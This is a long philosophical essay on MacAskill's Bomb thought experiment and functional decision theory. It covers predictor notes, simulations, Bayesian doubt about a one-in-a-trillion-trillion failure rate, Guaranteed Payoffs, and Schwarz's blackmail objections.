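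In Bomb, the note can tell the agent something about the bomb only if the predictor forecast something other than what the agent does after reading that note. To forecast the agent's response to the note, the predictor would have to write it before running the simulation, because the simulated agent must read the same note. But she decides about the bomb only after seeing the simulation's result, so the note could not carry any information about that decision.

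To leave an informative note, the predictor has to test a hypothetical one first. She drafts a note saying that she predicted Right and planted a bomb, and shows it to a simulation of the agent along with a simulated bomb. If the simulated agent takes Right, she plants a real bomb and leaves the note. If it takes Left, she leaves the box empty and throws the note away. In the second case, she has learned how the agent would respond to a note and a bomb that they will never see.

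*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) retells the case with transparent boxes, and replaces the $100 charge with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. An agent who sees a live bomb in Left and knows the predictor's rule can work out the forecast, even without the note.

The wording of the note also matters. In the comments on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), one commenter distinguishes two readings. If the note means that the predictor expected the agent to take Right whatever notes she showed them, the commenter would conclude that she had malfunctioned and take Right. If it means that she expected the agent to take Right on being told about a bomb, the commenter would take Left to influence what predictors expect of someone who reads such a note. Another commenter points out that the second version is a blackmail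 problem. As in mechanical blackmail, the threat is meant to reach only agents who would give in to it.

A predictor who reveals a forecast of an agent's action gives the agent a chance to defy it. The agent in the last row of the table does this, and no forecast about them comes true. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses machines built to defy any prediction they are given. Such a machine is physically possible, even in a deterministic world where the predictor knows the position and momentum of every particle.

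A commenter under the 2025 post works out what this means for Bomb. Suppose the predictor leaves a note with probability n, and her notes are truthful with probability t, whatever she has forecast. An agent could take Left if there is no note, and otherwise do the opposite of the forecast in the note. This agent falsifies the predictor's forecast whenever there is a truthful note, so her failure rate is at least n × t. For her failure rate to be 10^-24 even with this agent, n × t can be at most 10^-24. So a predictor who forecasts what agents will do, and who is this reliable about every possible agent, almost never leaves a truthful note.

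A predictor who forecasts the response to one particular note avoids this result. The defiant agent would take Left on reading in the note that she forecast Right, so she forecasts Left and leaves that box empty. If the agent then pays $100 to take Right, just to spite her, her forecast of what they would have done on seeing a bomb was still correct. But nobody can check this, because she leaves out the bomb whenever she forecasts Left.

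### How agents get into the problem

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, the researcher Abram Demski proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario". He calls this procedure the construction and judges agents by how well they do in it overall. The construction supplies the probabilities that UDT needs. UDT gives two different answers because showing the simulation an empty box and showing it a bomb are two different constructions.

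We can easily invent a third construction. An experimenter plants a bomb in Left for everybody who enters the room and hands each of them a note with the story about the predictor. The agent sees exactly what MacAskill describes, but the story is false and everyone who takes Left burns. A UDT agent who knows this is the construction takes Right.

MacAskill asks what someone should do now, with the bomb in front of them, while Demski asks how a whole range of possible agents would fare. One might object that this changes the question, and Demski partly agrees. MacAskill does describe the problem from the position of someone who already knows about the bomb, and UDT does in a sense "change the problem" by evaluating it with the earlier probabilities. But Demski thinks this is justified because MacAskill's description also covers other outcomes, by giving a failure rate and a rule for when the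 predictor leaves Left empty. If MacAskill had said only that Left is certainly terrible and Right costs a little, that would be the same problem under CDT and EDT but a radically different one under FDT.

In the comments under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), two participants have a similar argument about whether the situation in the thought experiment is real. One says that for an agent who would take Left, it is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination. On this view, readers who assume it is real are considering a different problem from the one FDT's supporters are solving. The other replies that anything happening to an agent is real by definition, and asks what the thought experiment could be about if the situation in it is not supposed to be real.

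Demski's rule is good for working out how likely the bomb was. But CDT and EDT agents who have seen the bomb already know what would happen if they took each box, so they can choose without knowing how the situation was constructed. UDT agents do need to know this, but that isn't evidence that CDT and EDT agents choose badly. It does mean that "UDT takes Left in Bomb" is incomplete, because UDT takes Right in some situations that look the same to the agent.

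### A predictor who never fails

Demski adds that some problems can't be set up consistently for certain agents. This happens in Bomb if the predictor's failure rate is exactly zero and she shows the simulation a bomb. An agent who would take Left then never finds a bomb there, so it is contradictory to suppose that they see the bomb and take Left.

Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* examines the same difficulty in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is never wrong never gives a lift to anyone who would refuse to pay. If we ask whether such a person acts rationally in the city, we have assumed a contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so we could "prove" both that refusing is rational and that it is not.

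The contradiction disappears if the driver makes even a few mistakes. Leong imagines a driver who draws a number from 1 to 10,000, always gives the lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. If she draws 120, we can still ask what a person who refuses to pay would have done in the city if she had drawn 1. So one way to deal with perfect predictors is to treat them as though they had a tiny failure rate. But Leong notes that agents may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one.

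In Bomb, for example, a UDT agent who regards burning as infinitely bad takes Right at any failure rate above zero. But if the failure rate is exactly zero, the policy of taking Left never leads to burning and costs nothing. Giving the predictor an imaginary failure rate, however small, would therefore produce the wrong answer here.

Leong's own solution is to distinguish a situation from an input that represents it. Someone who refuses to pay cannot be in the city, but their decision procedure can still receive an input that describes being there, and it will return "refuse". In the formal version, one procedure turns a sequence of observations into a number that labels a state of the world, and a second turns that number into an act. The second procedure needs only the number, so it returns an act even if no consistent world contains both this agent and those observations. A perfect predictor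 can therefore predict how an agent responds to an input, even when it makes no sense to ask what the agent would do in the corresponding situation. Leong later realised that UDT already does something very similar, since its policies assign acts even to observations that the agent could never make.

A perfect predictor in Bomb would run the agent's decision procedure on the input "there is a bomb in Left". If the procedure returns Left, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the real agent pays nothing. If it returns Right, the predictor plants the bomb, and the real agent pays $100. The costs in the imperfect case approach these amounts as e shrinks, provided that L is finite.

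Some supporters of these theories say that *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, the title of a 2017 MIRI exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent about the paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take Left makes it inconsistent for the real box to contain a bomb, and on this view that is the purpose of the decision.

A commenter put this motto to Leong under *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a later post. Leong replied that if the agent and the world are both fully specified, the bad outcome was inconsistent all along, and it is not clear why we should count it as something the agent could have chosen. An agent cannot make their present situation inconsistent, because they are already in it, but someone can write a program that could never be put in a certain situation. The motto fits Bomb even less well, because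 MacAskill gives the predictor a failure rate above zero. An agent who would take Left makes the bomb very improbable, but not inconsistent, and an agent who sees the bomb has not prevented it.

The same post describes a further problem with perfect predictors. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who sees the million can infer that they will take only box B, so there is no choice left to evaluate. EDT agents have a related difficulty, because they cannot condition on an act that has probability zero. Leong restores the choice by erasing some of the agent's knowledge, including that the box is full. Two consistent cases remain. In one the agent takes only box B and gets $1,000,000, and in the other they find it empty, take both boxes, and get $1,000. For Bomb, the equivalent step would erase the agent's knowledge that there is a bomb in Left. The comparison would then favour Left,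 but a critic like MacAskill has no reason to allow that step, because the bomb is the agent's whole reason for taking Right.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Suppose a perfect predictor simulates an agent who would take Left, and shows the simulation a bomb. Only the simulation ever sees a bomb, so such an agent who sees one might conclude that they are the simulation. The predictor MacAskill describes can make mistakes, so the agent could not be certain of this, but they might think it very likely.

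*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* makes a similar argument against MacAskill's claim that FDT agents take Left in full knowledge that they will burn to death. According to the post, they don't know this, because they cannot tell whether they are the real agent or the simulation. If they could tell, the simulation would be receiving different input from the real agent, so its output would no longer show what the real agent would do. If a simulated agent takes Left, nobody burns, and the real agent finds an empty box and keeps the $100.

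The post compares Bomb with Identical Rooms, in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts the agent to sleep in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. The agent wakes up with no memory of the toss and may take a box, which contains $10,000 on heads and a $100 fine on tails. Taking the box has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so the agent should take it. The post says it makes no sense to ask what the agent should do given that the coin landed tails, because the agent cannot know how it landed. It accuses MacAskill of asking this kind of question.

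Identical Rooms, however, stipulates the even odds. MacAskill doesn't give the odds that the agent is the simulation, so we have to work them out, and they depend on what the agent expects to do.

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, which always sees a bomb, and the agent gives equal weight to every observer who sees what the agent sees. The agent reasons causally, as CDT requires, and cares what happens to the real person, even if the agent is the simulation. If the agent is real, Left costs L and Right costs $100. If the agent is the simulation, their act affects only the forecast, and the real person will respond to any bomb as the agent now expects to respond.

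If the agent expects to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb for certain and the real person sees one with probability e. The chance of being real is therefore e/(1 + e), or about e. If the agent expects to take Right, the real person sees a bomb with probability 1 − e, so the chance of being real is (1 − e)/(2 − e), or about one half.

| The agent expects to take | Chance of being real | Expected cost of Left | Expected cost of Right |
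|---|---|---|---|
| Left | about e | about 2e × L | about L |
| Right | about 1/2 | about L/2 | about $100 |

In the first row, Left is far better. The agent is almost certainly the simulation, so taking Left almost certainly gives the real person an empty box. Taking Left ends in burning only if the agent is real after all or the predictor misreads the simulation, each of which has a probability of about e. Taking Right would almost certainly put a bomb in front of the real person, who the agent believes would then take Left and burn.

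In the second row, taking Left has an even chance of killing the real person and an even chance of saving them $100. Right is better if L is more than about $200. If L is $10 million, Left has an expected cost of about $5 million.

So an agent who expects to take Left has good reason to take it, and the same is true of Right. Causal reasoning with these beliefs therefore permits both the policy that is better, as judged before anybody looks into the boxes, and the worse one.

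Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this approach in general. They start from the ordinary Newcomb problem, where a CDT agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, since doing so in the simulation would make the predictor fill it. They then look for reasonable beliefs about one's own location that would make CDT agree with the policy that is best before any observation. Some of their methods assume that the world runs simulations of the agent, but another, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does not. For each method, they prove that under certain conditions the policies CDT allows include the best one. CDT can also allow other policies, as it does in Bomb.

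A small chance of being the simulation is enough in the transparent Newcomb problem, but not in Bomb. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that CDT and EDT agents who see a full box should take only that box if they might be simulated. A simulated agent who does so gains about $1,000,000 for the real one, while a real agent who does so gives up $1,000. The chance of being simulated therefore needs to be only about one in 1,000. The post puts it at two-thirds if the predictor runs one simulation with a full box and one with an empty box. (An agent who expects to take only box B and has seen that it is full should lower this to one half, because one of the two simulations sees an empty box.)

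In Bomb, the large loss, L, falls on the real agent. For someone who expects the real agent to pay the $100, Left is better only if the chance of being real is below $100/L. When L is $10 million, that threshold is one in 100,000, so a 50% chance of being the simulation is far too low to justify choosing Left.

### Agents who care only about themselves

So far, the agent has cared about the real person even if that person is somebody else. The commenter who noticed the ambiguity in MacAskill's case also considers an agent who cares only about what happens to the one making this choice, here and now. The commenter calls these values selfish "in an indexical way". Indexical words, such as "I" and "here", refer to different things depending on who uses them and where.

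If this agent is the simulation, their choice makes no difference to them, because the simulation ends once they have chosen. If they are real, taking Left burns them. Let p be the chance that they are real and L the loss from burning. The expected loss is p × L for Left and p × $100 for Right, so p cancels and the agent takes Right, even if they are almost certain of being the simulation.

UDT cannot represent indexically selfish values. It assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, and a history does not specify which person is "me". UDT can give one copy of an agent more weight than another, but it must fix the weights in advance and cannot let each copy favour itself. The commenter concludes that one version of Bomb works as an objection to UDT, at least as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such values. The commenter sees no such problem for AI, since there seems to be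 no good reason to build a system with indexically selfish values.

Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want, before opening their eyes, to bind themselves to taking Left, because they might turn out to be either the real agent or the simulation. With an even chance of each, the Left policy costs them about e × L/2 and the Right policy about $50. On this view, the person who ends up taking Right has failed to make a useful commitment. The first commenter agrees that the commitment would have been useful, but points out that the person did not make it, so taking Right seems rational given their values. The second commenter accepts this.

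They then discuss whether a selfish person could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who saw a bomb and had not committed themselves. UDT would then recommend Right. The first commenter sees nothing wrong with the reasoning, but says such a person would no longer be selfish in the original sense, because they would care about every copy that fits a description instead of about themselves.

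### Prediction without simulation

All of these arguments about self-location require a simulation that the agent might turn out to be. MacAskill includes one, but he could easily have left it out. A commenter under the 2025 post suggests replacing it with a careful analysis of the agent's brain, from which the predictor deduces what the agent would do. FDT would still recommend Left, because the forecast would still depend on the agent's decision procedure. But the agent would have no particular reason to doubt that they were the real person looking at a real bomb. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* raises the same possibility for the transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor might use high-level reasoning instead of a complete simulation.

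A commenter under MacAskill's essay mentions, without arguing for it, the answer that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious agent must itself be conscious. This seems too strong as a general claim. People often predict correctly that a friend will refuse to pay $100 for nothing, and nobody thinks that this creates a second conscious friend. Perhaps a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion would require a far more detailed model. But the detail needed depends on how hard the agent is to predict, and a person who has firmly decided what to do about such bombs might be quite easy to predict.

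FDT does not require the agent to doubt who they are. The forecast can depend on their decision procedure whether the predictor simulated them, studied their brain, or reasoned from their source code. Suppose an FDT agent is certain of being the real person, and the predictor forecast their response to a bomb with MacAskill's failure rate. The agent still takes Left. Uncertainty about being the simulation might excuse some agents who take Left, but it cannot justify FDT's recommendation to this one, who knows that the bomb is real and that they will burn.

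## What should the agent believe after seeing the prediction fail?

Someone who is sure they would take Left, and then finds a bomb there, has seen something that should happen once in a trillion trillion times. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* responds that the agent is more likely to have the wrong information about the predictor than to have seen such a rare failure. If so, the agent may not be justified in using a failure rate of 10^-24, and the calculation that favours Left depends on that rate.

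### Weighing one improbable explanation against another

An improbable observation is not in itself a sign that anything is wrong. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10^67, and nobody who deals one concludes that the dealer cheated. What counts is how probable the observation is on one hypothesis compared with another. For hypotheses H1 and H2 and evidence E, the odds form of Bayes' rule is

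P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each hypothesis. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a billion can therefore become more probable than one that seemed nearly certain, if the evidence is improbable enough under the second hypothesis.

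In a section of his textbook headed *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses an experiment in which Mrs Stewart guessed correctly 25.36% of the time, where chance would give 20%. Over 37,100 guesses, the probability of getting exactly that score by luck is less than one in 10^138. Jaynes warns against drawing a conclusion before asking whether the score is also improbable if she is telepathic. Cheating could also explain the score, and someone who thought beforehand that cheating was more likely than telepathy should come away believing that she cheated.

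In Bomb, a genuine one-in-a-trillion-trillion failure plays the part of luck. Its rivals are that the stated failure rate is false, that the note is dishonest, that the agent's eyes are deceiving them, and that the agent is wrong about which box they would take. (The agent might also be the simulation, as the previous section discussed. Here they are certain that they are not.)

### A predictor who only tosses a coin

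Suppose the agent starts with a small probability d that the predictor is a fraud, who tossed a coin and planted a bomb if it came up heads. If the agent would take Left, a fraud plants a bomb with probability 1/2 and a reliable predictor does so with probability e. After the agent sees the bomb, the odds of "coin-tosser" to "reliable" are

d × 1/2 : (1 − d) × e

which is very close to d/2 : e. If d is one in a billion, the odds are 5 × 10^-10 to 10^-24, or 5 × 10^14 to 1. The agent began by almost completely trusting the predictor and should now be almost certain that she was a fraud.

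An agent who would take Right learns very little from the same bomb. A reliable predictor would almost certainly have planted one for them, while a fraud had an even chance of doing so, so the odds that the predictor is a fraud fall by half.

FDT and UDT agents do not use these revised odds when they choose, but d is one of the probabilities they held before looking into the boxes, so it still enters their calculation. If the agent has the policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb, they will see one with probability

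(1 − d) × e + d/2

This is the effective failure rate, which is about d/2 when d is much larger than e. The policy of taking Right still costs just under $100, so Left is the better policy only if L, the loss from burning, is less than about $200/d.

We need a realistic value for L to judge how much doubt this takes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Like L, this figure measures the value of small reductions in risk. At that rate, removing a one in 100,000 chance of death is worth $142.

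| Prior probability of a coin-tosser (d) | Effective failure rate | Break-even loss | FDT and UDT agents with L = $14.2 million take |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 10^-24 | $10^26 | Left |
| 1 in a billion | 5 × 10^-10 | $200 billion | Left |
| 1 in a million | 5 × 10^-7 | $200 million | Left |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10^-5 | $2 million | Right |

The choice changes when d is about one in 71,000. Burning slowly is worse than most of the deaths that a transport department tries to prevent, so L should probably be higher. If L were ten times higher, a doubt of one in 710,000 would be enough to change the choice. It would be strange to have less doubt than that about a dead stranger who says she is never wrong. So an FDT agent with fairly ordinary beliefs pays the $100, like everyone else.

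Such an agent does not have to conclude that the predictor was a fraud, because a reliable predictor would have left a bomb for someone who would take Right. The agent takes Right because of the doubt they had before they looked.

The kind of doubt matters as well as the amount. To an agent who would take Left, a fraud who plants a bomb for everybody is twice as dangerous as one who decides by coin toss whether to plant it, so the break-even loss is half as large. But if the agent only suspects that the true failure rate is one in a billion instead of one in a trillion trillion, the break-even loss is still about $100 billion, and the FDT agent still takes Left.

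### Where a failure rate of 10^-24 could come from

Nobody could establish this failure rate by watching the predictor work. As a rule of thumb, a run of n successes supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. The agent would therefore need to see about 3 × 10^24 correct forecasts in a row, and a predictor who had made a million forecasts every second since the Big Bang would still have made fewer than 10^24. The figure would have to come from an argument about how her method works, and that argument could be mistaken.

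Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion really gives P(X | A), the probability of X if its own argument is sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

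In their example, a solid-looking argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times the reported figure. However small P(X | A) is, P(X) cannot be smaller than the second term.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top journals do. They also discuss a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had calculated that the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3%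 chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. (Their corrected estimate was lower still, at less than 10^-12 per year, so the gap had not concealed a danger.)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same principle to a probability even smaller than the one in Bomb. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the probability of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster was below 10^-40. A risk that small would be safe to ignore even with the Earth at stake, but the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than 10^-40.

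The coin-tosser is a simple case of this formula. "Not A" is the proposition that the predictor is a fraud, P(not A) is d, and the probability of a bomb given "not A" is 1/2. Ord and colleagues use a one in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed. If the agent gave that chance to an argument for the predictor's reliability, the effective failure rate would be at least one in 2,000 and the break-even loss about $200,000, so almost anyone following FDT would take Right. If a flaw in the argument would lead to a bomb only one time in 1,000, the break-even loss would be $100 million, and many would still take Left. So the agent also has to consider how often the predictor would fail if the argument for her reliability were flawed.

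Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is extremely low, uncertainty about the argument behind it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value would be higher. They do not think that all tiny probabilities are suspect. If we could never get probabilities below one in a million right, nobody could run a lottery. Independent arguments for the same conclusion also make it more trustworthy, since they would all have to fail together. But MacAskill does not describe any argument for the predictor's reliability, so we cannot say how much trust it would deserve.

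### The note and the agent's eyes

The predictor might be reliable and have lied in the note about why she planted the bomb. Suppose the agent assigns a prior probability h to her planting a bomb regardless of her prediction, and e is the probability of a genuine failure. For an agent who would take Left, the odds after seeing the bomb that she lied rather than failed are h : e. If h is one in a trillion and e is one in a trillion trillion, the odds are a trillion to one.

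One of MacAskill's commenters concludes that the agent should ignore the note, because the predictor is dead and can't be asked what she meant by it, and should take Left with the usual trillion-trillion-to-one chance of survival. But the boxes are open, so the agent can see the bomb without relying on the note. Distrusting the note doesn't make the bomb less dangerous, and it removes the agent's grounds for thinking that their policy could have prevented the bomb from being there.

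Doubts about what the agent sees favour Left instead, because the bomb might be a dummy or a hallucination, in which case taking Left is free. Human eyesight is far less reliable than the predictor is supposed to be, so an agent who was certain of her reliability and certain that they would take Left should think it far more likely that they were hallucinating than that she had failed.

How much this helps depends on how else a real bomb could have got there. Let s be the prior probability that the agent would see a bomb when there is no real one, and r the prior probability of a real bomb for an agent who would take Left. Once the agent sees a bomb, the probability that it is real is r/(r + s). With L at $14.2 million, even a CDT or EDT agent would take Left if that probability were below one in 142,000. If d is one in a billion and we ignore other frauds, r is about 5 × 10^-10, so s would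 have to be above roughly one in 14,000 for such an agent to take Left.

That might be a reasonable probability for a dummy bomb. But only an agent who already expects to take Left can reason this way. One who expects to take Right should think the bomb is almost certainly real, because a reliable predictor would have planted a real one for them. The value of s also hardly affects FDT's comparison of policies, which depends on how often the agent would meet a real bomb.

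### What the bomb reveals about the agent

So far the agent has known which box they would take. Most people don't know this about themselves, at least not with the certainty that these numbers require. Let q be the agent's prior probability that they would take Left on seeing a bomb, and suppose that they trust the predictor completely. Seeing the bomb changes the odds of "I will take Left" to "I will take Right" to

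q × e : (1 − q) × (1 − e)

The odds are about 10^-24 to 1 if q is one half, and about 10^-18 to 1 if the agent was 99.9999% sure of taking Left. They are even only if the agent's prior probability of not taking Left was as small as e. An agent less sure than that should conclude, on seeing the bomb, that it will take Right.

This remains true when the agent has the other doubts. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that they would take Left and assigns a probability of one in a billion to each kind of fraud and one in a million to a dummy or a hallucination.

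| Explanation | Prior probability of this and of seeing a bomb | Probability after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would take Right, and the predictor knew it | 0.1 | 99.999% |
| The agent would take Left, and the bomb is not real | 9 × 10^-7 | 9 in a million |
| The agent would take Left, and the predictor plants bombs for everyone | 9 × 10^-10 | 9 in a billion |
| The agent would take Left, and the predictor tosses a coin | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 4.5 in a billion |
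| The agent would take Left, and the predictor genuinely failed | 9 × 10^-25 | 9 × 10^-24 |

The priors are invented, but which explanations are most and least likely does not depend much on them. People are usually less certain about their own future choices than about whether they can see a bomb, and a genuine prediction failure is the least likely explanation under almost any assumptions.

An agent who has just persuaded themselves to take Left should therefore expect to change their mind or lose their nerve. This expectation gives them no reason to take Right, because it reflects what the predictor's simulation did and does not make either box better or worse. If a friend who knows you well says that you will order the fish, you might sensibly bet on it, but you still have to decide what you want to eat. An agent who took Right *because* the predictor had forecast it would be treating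 the forecast as a reason, and could have defended Left in the same way if the predictor had forecast Left. The reasons for taking Right are that Left contains a bomb and that $100 is a small price for avoiding it.

The forecast also depends on the agent's uncertainty about themselves. One of MacAskill's commenters points out that people constantly face such uncertainty, but that it does not fit a mathematically specified decision theory. A procedure with a hidden disposition to do something other than what FDT recommends is not FDT. An agent who knows that they follow FDT perfectly, and who has done the calculation, has a q of either one or zero. If q is one, seeing the bomb cannot change the agent's belief about what they will do, so it can only be evidence for the other explanations.

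### Can a thought experiment rule these doubts out?

A defender of Bomb can reply that a thought experiment may stipulate what the agent believes. We can set d, h and s to zero and q to one. The agent then believes that the bomb is real and the predictor has failed, since no other explanation is left. These beliefs are consistent, and given them, FDT recommends Left for almost any finite L. Saying that a real person would suspect a trick does not answer MacAskill's question.

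MacAskill needs a stipulation of this kind because he uses Bomb to show that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He anticipates the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle would cover agents who are only nearly certain.

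This is a good answer about the bomb. With L at $14.2 million, CDT and EDT agents take Right as long as the bomb has more than a one in 142,000 chance of being real. But FDT recommends Left only to an agent who is also extremely confident in the predictor, and the agent cannot see her failure rate by looking into a box. MacAskill's objection requires the agent to believe that the bomb is real and also to have this confidence in the predictor, because without that confidence FDT recommends Right, as he does.

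Demski raises a different objection, that an agent who was certain of everything would also be certain of their own act and of the utility they were about to receive. So the certainty in Guaranteed Payoffs cannot include certainty about the agent's choice.

FDT's supporters cannot rely on realistic doubt either. An FDT agent with a d of one in 10,000 takes Right because the Left policy looked too dangerous in advance, not because there is a bomb in front of them. If the same agent valued L at $1 million, they would take Left and burn. Someone who thinks that seeing the bomb should decide the choice will still think that FDT chooses for the wrong reasons, even when it gives the right answer.

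The stipulation does make our reactions to the case less trustworthy. Readers can be told to believe in a failure rate of 10^-24, but they have never encountered anything that reliable, and their horror at taking Left may come partly from doubts that the case rules out. Another commenter under MacAskill's essay suspects that people have a bias about small probabilities in general. The commenter thinks most people would refuse to press a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although no predictor is involved and the risk is far smaller than those they accept every day.

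The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, and perhaps using a less reliable predictor. Suppose the predictor fails once in 100 times. The Left policy then costs $10 on average and the Right policy costs $99. Left is better for any failure rate below one in 11. An agent who sees the fine in Left can pay $100 to avoid it. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while FDT agents take Left and pay the $1,000.

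Ordinary doubt about the predictor's reliability makes little difference in this version. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the predictor tosses a coin, the expected cost of the Left policy rises only to about $10.50. An agent who would take Left and sees the fine waiting should still put the odds at about 20 to 1 that the predictor is reliable and has made one of her occasional mistakes. The agent can therefore still believe the whole description of the problem after seeing the prediction fail. If someone still thinks it irrational to pay $1,000 instead of $100, the reason cannot be a fear of burning or disbelief in a one-in-a-trillion-trillion failure rate.

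## Is it rational to follow a policy in the one case where it loses?

An FDT agent who takes the $1,000 fine knows that Right would leave them $900 better off. They take Left because a policy of taking Left costs less on average. MacAskill and other critics think the average is irrelevant once the agent has seen the fine. FDT's supporters think the agent should still choose by the average, because agents who would switch to Right if they saw a fine nearly always see one.

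### Choosing with nothing left to find out

MacAskill argues against FDT using Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that agents who are certain of the state and the payoffs should choose the act with the highest payoff. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that any plausible decision theory should meet this condition. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and an agent who has none can compare the payoffs directly.

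Followers of CDT and EDT can both accept the principle, because if the agent is certain of the state, it makes no difference whether they condition on an act or intervene to bring it about. But anyone who thinks agents should choose policies by the probabilities they held before looking must reject it. A UDT agent agrees that Right has the better outcome in the situation they are in, but denies that only this situation counts. One of MacAskill's commenters complains that applying the principle amounts to little more than judging FDT by the standards of CDT.

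MacAskill's fallback, a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain, has the same difficulty. He doesn't write it out, but the obvious version would require agents to maximise expected utility using the probabilities they hold after looking, which is what UDT's supporters dispute. Guaranteed Payoffs is therefore a clear statement of the critics' view, but not an independent argument for it.

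Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, asks what the agent is able to choose. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone with a secret that would ruin them, and a blackmailer who will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will happen to them again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The victim has already received the threat, so they can only choose between losing $1 and being ruined. Likewise, the agent in Bomb cannot choose to find Left empty.

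In another of Schwarz's cases, the outcome that can no longer happen is never having been born. Someone is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make their own life miserable. They have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT tells them to have the child. But they already exist, and a CDT agent in the same position stays childless and has a much better life.

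The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that the rarity of Bomb is irrelevant, and gives a case in which the loss is common. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and simulates each of them. She wakes only those who, she forecasts, would painfully cut off their own leg 30 years later, for no further benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth W to the agent and cutting off the leg costs C, the two policies are worth

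Cut: 0.999 × (W − C)

Don't cut: 0.001 × W

An FDT agent cuts off the leg if C is less than about 99.9% of W. Nearly everyone with this policy wakes up, and they all lose a leg, although by then they have been awake for 30 years and nothing can put them back to sleep. If this seems irrational, it cannot be because the agent gave too little weight to an improbable situation.

Schwarz admits that judgements like these are not proof. He thinks it insane to refuse the blackmailer $1, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay. Schwarz sees no neutral premise that either side could use to convince the other.

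### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that FDT agents get more utility. MacAskill objects that they use this claim in several senses. Sometimes they mean that agents who follow FDT throughout their lives do better, sometimes that FDT agents do better on average over many repetitions of one problem, and sometimes that FDT agents get more expected utility, without saying when the agent calculates it.

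In the version of Bomb with the fine, the answer depends on which agents we compare. Among agents who see a fine, those who take Right lose $100 and those who take Left lose $1,000. Among all agents who enter the room, those who would take Right on seeing a fine lose $99 on average, and those who would take Left lose $10. Schwarz draws the same distinction for blackmail. He accepts that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should care about all the situations it might face, but he doesn't think this settles what a victim should do on receiving a threat.

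MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference between a standard of success and a procedure for meeting it. The standard is checkmating the opponent's king, and the procedure is to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, whereas most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are about which procedure it would be best to follow. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, for example, it would be better to follow another theory.

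Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on the theory that led them to do it. MacAskill points out that Yudkowsky and Soares have no precise definition of fair problems. Demski agrees that the paper should have given one for at least a simple setting, and suggests single-player games, where the payoffs depend only on the moves.

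Schwarz adds that an engineer could build an agent that resists blackmail without using FDT. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse to pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. But this design changes what the agent wants. That may be reasonable for blackmail, since many people already have this kind of pride, but for Bomb the engineer would have to build an agent that would rather burn to death than pay $100.

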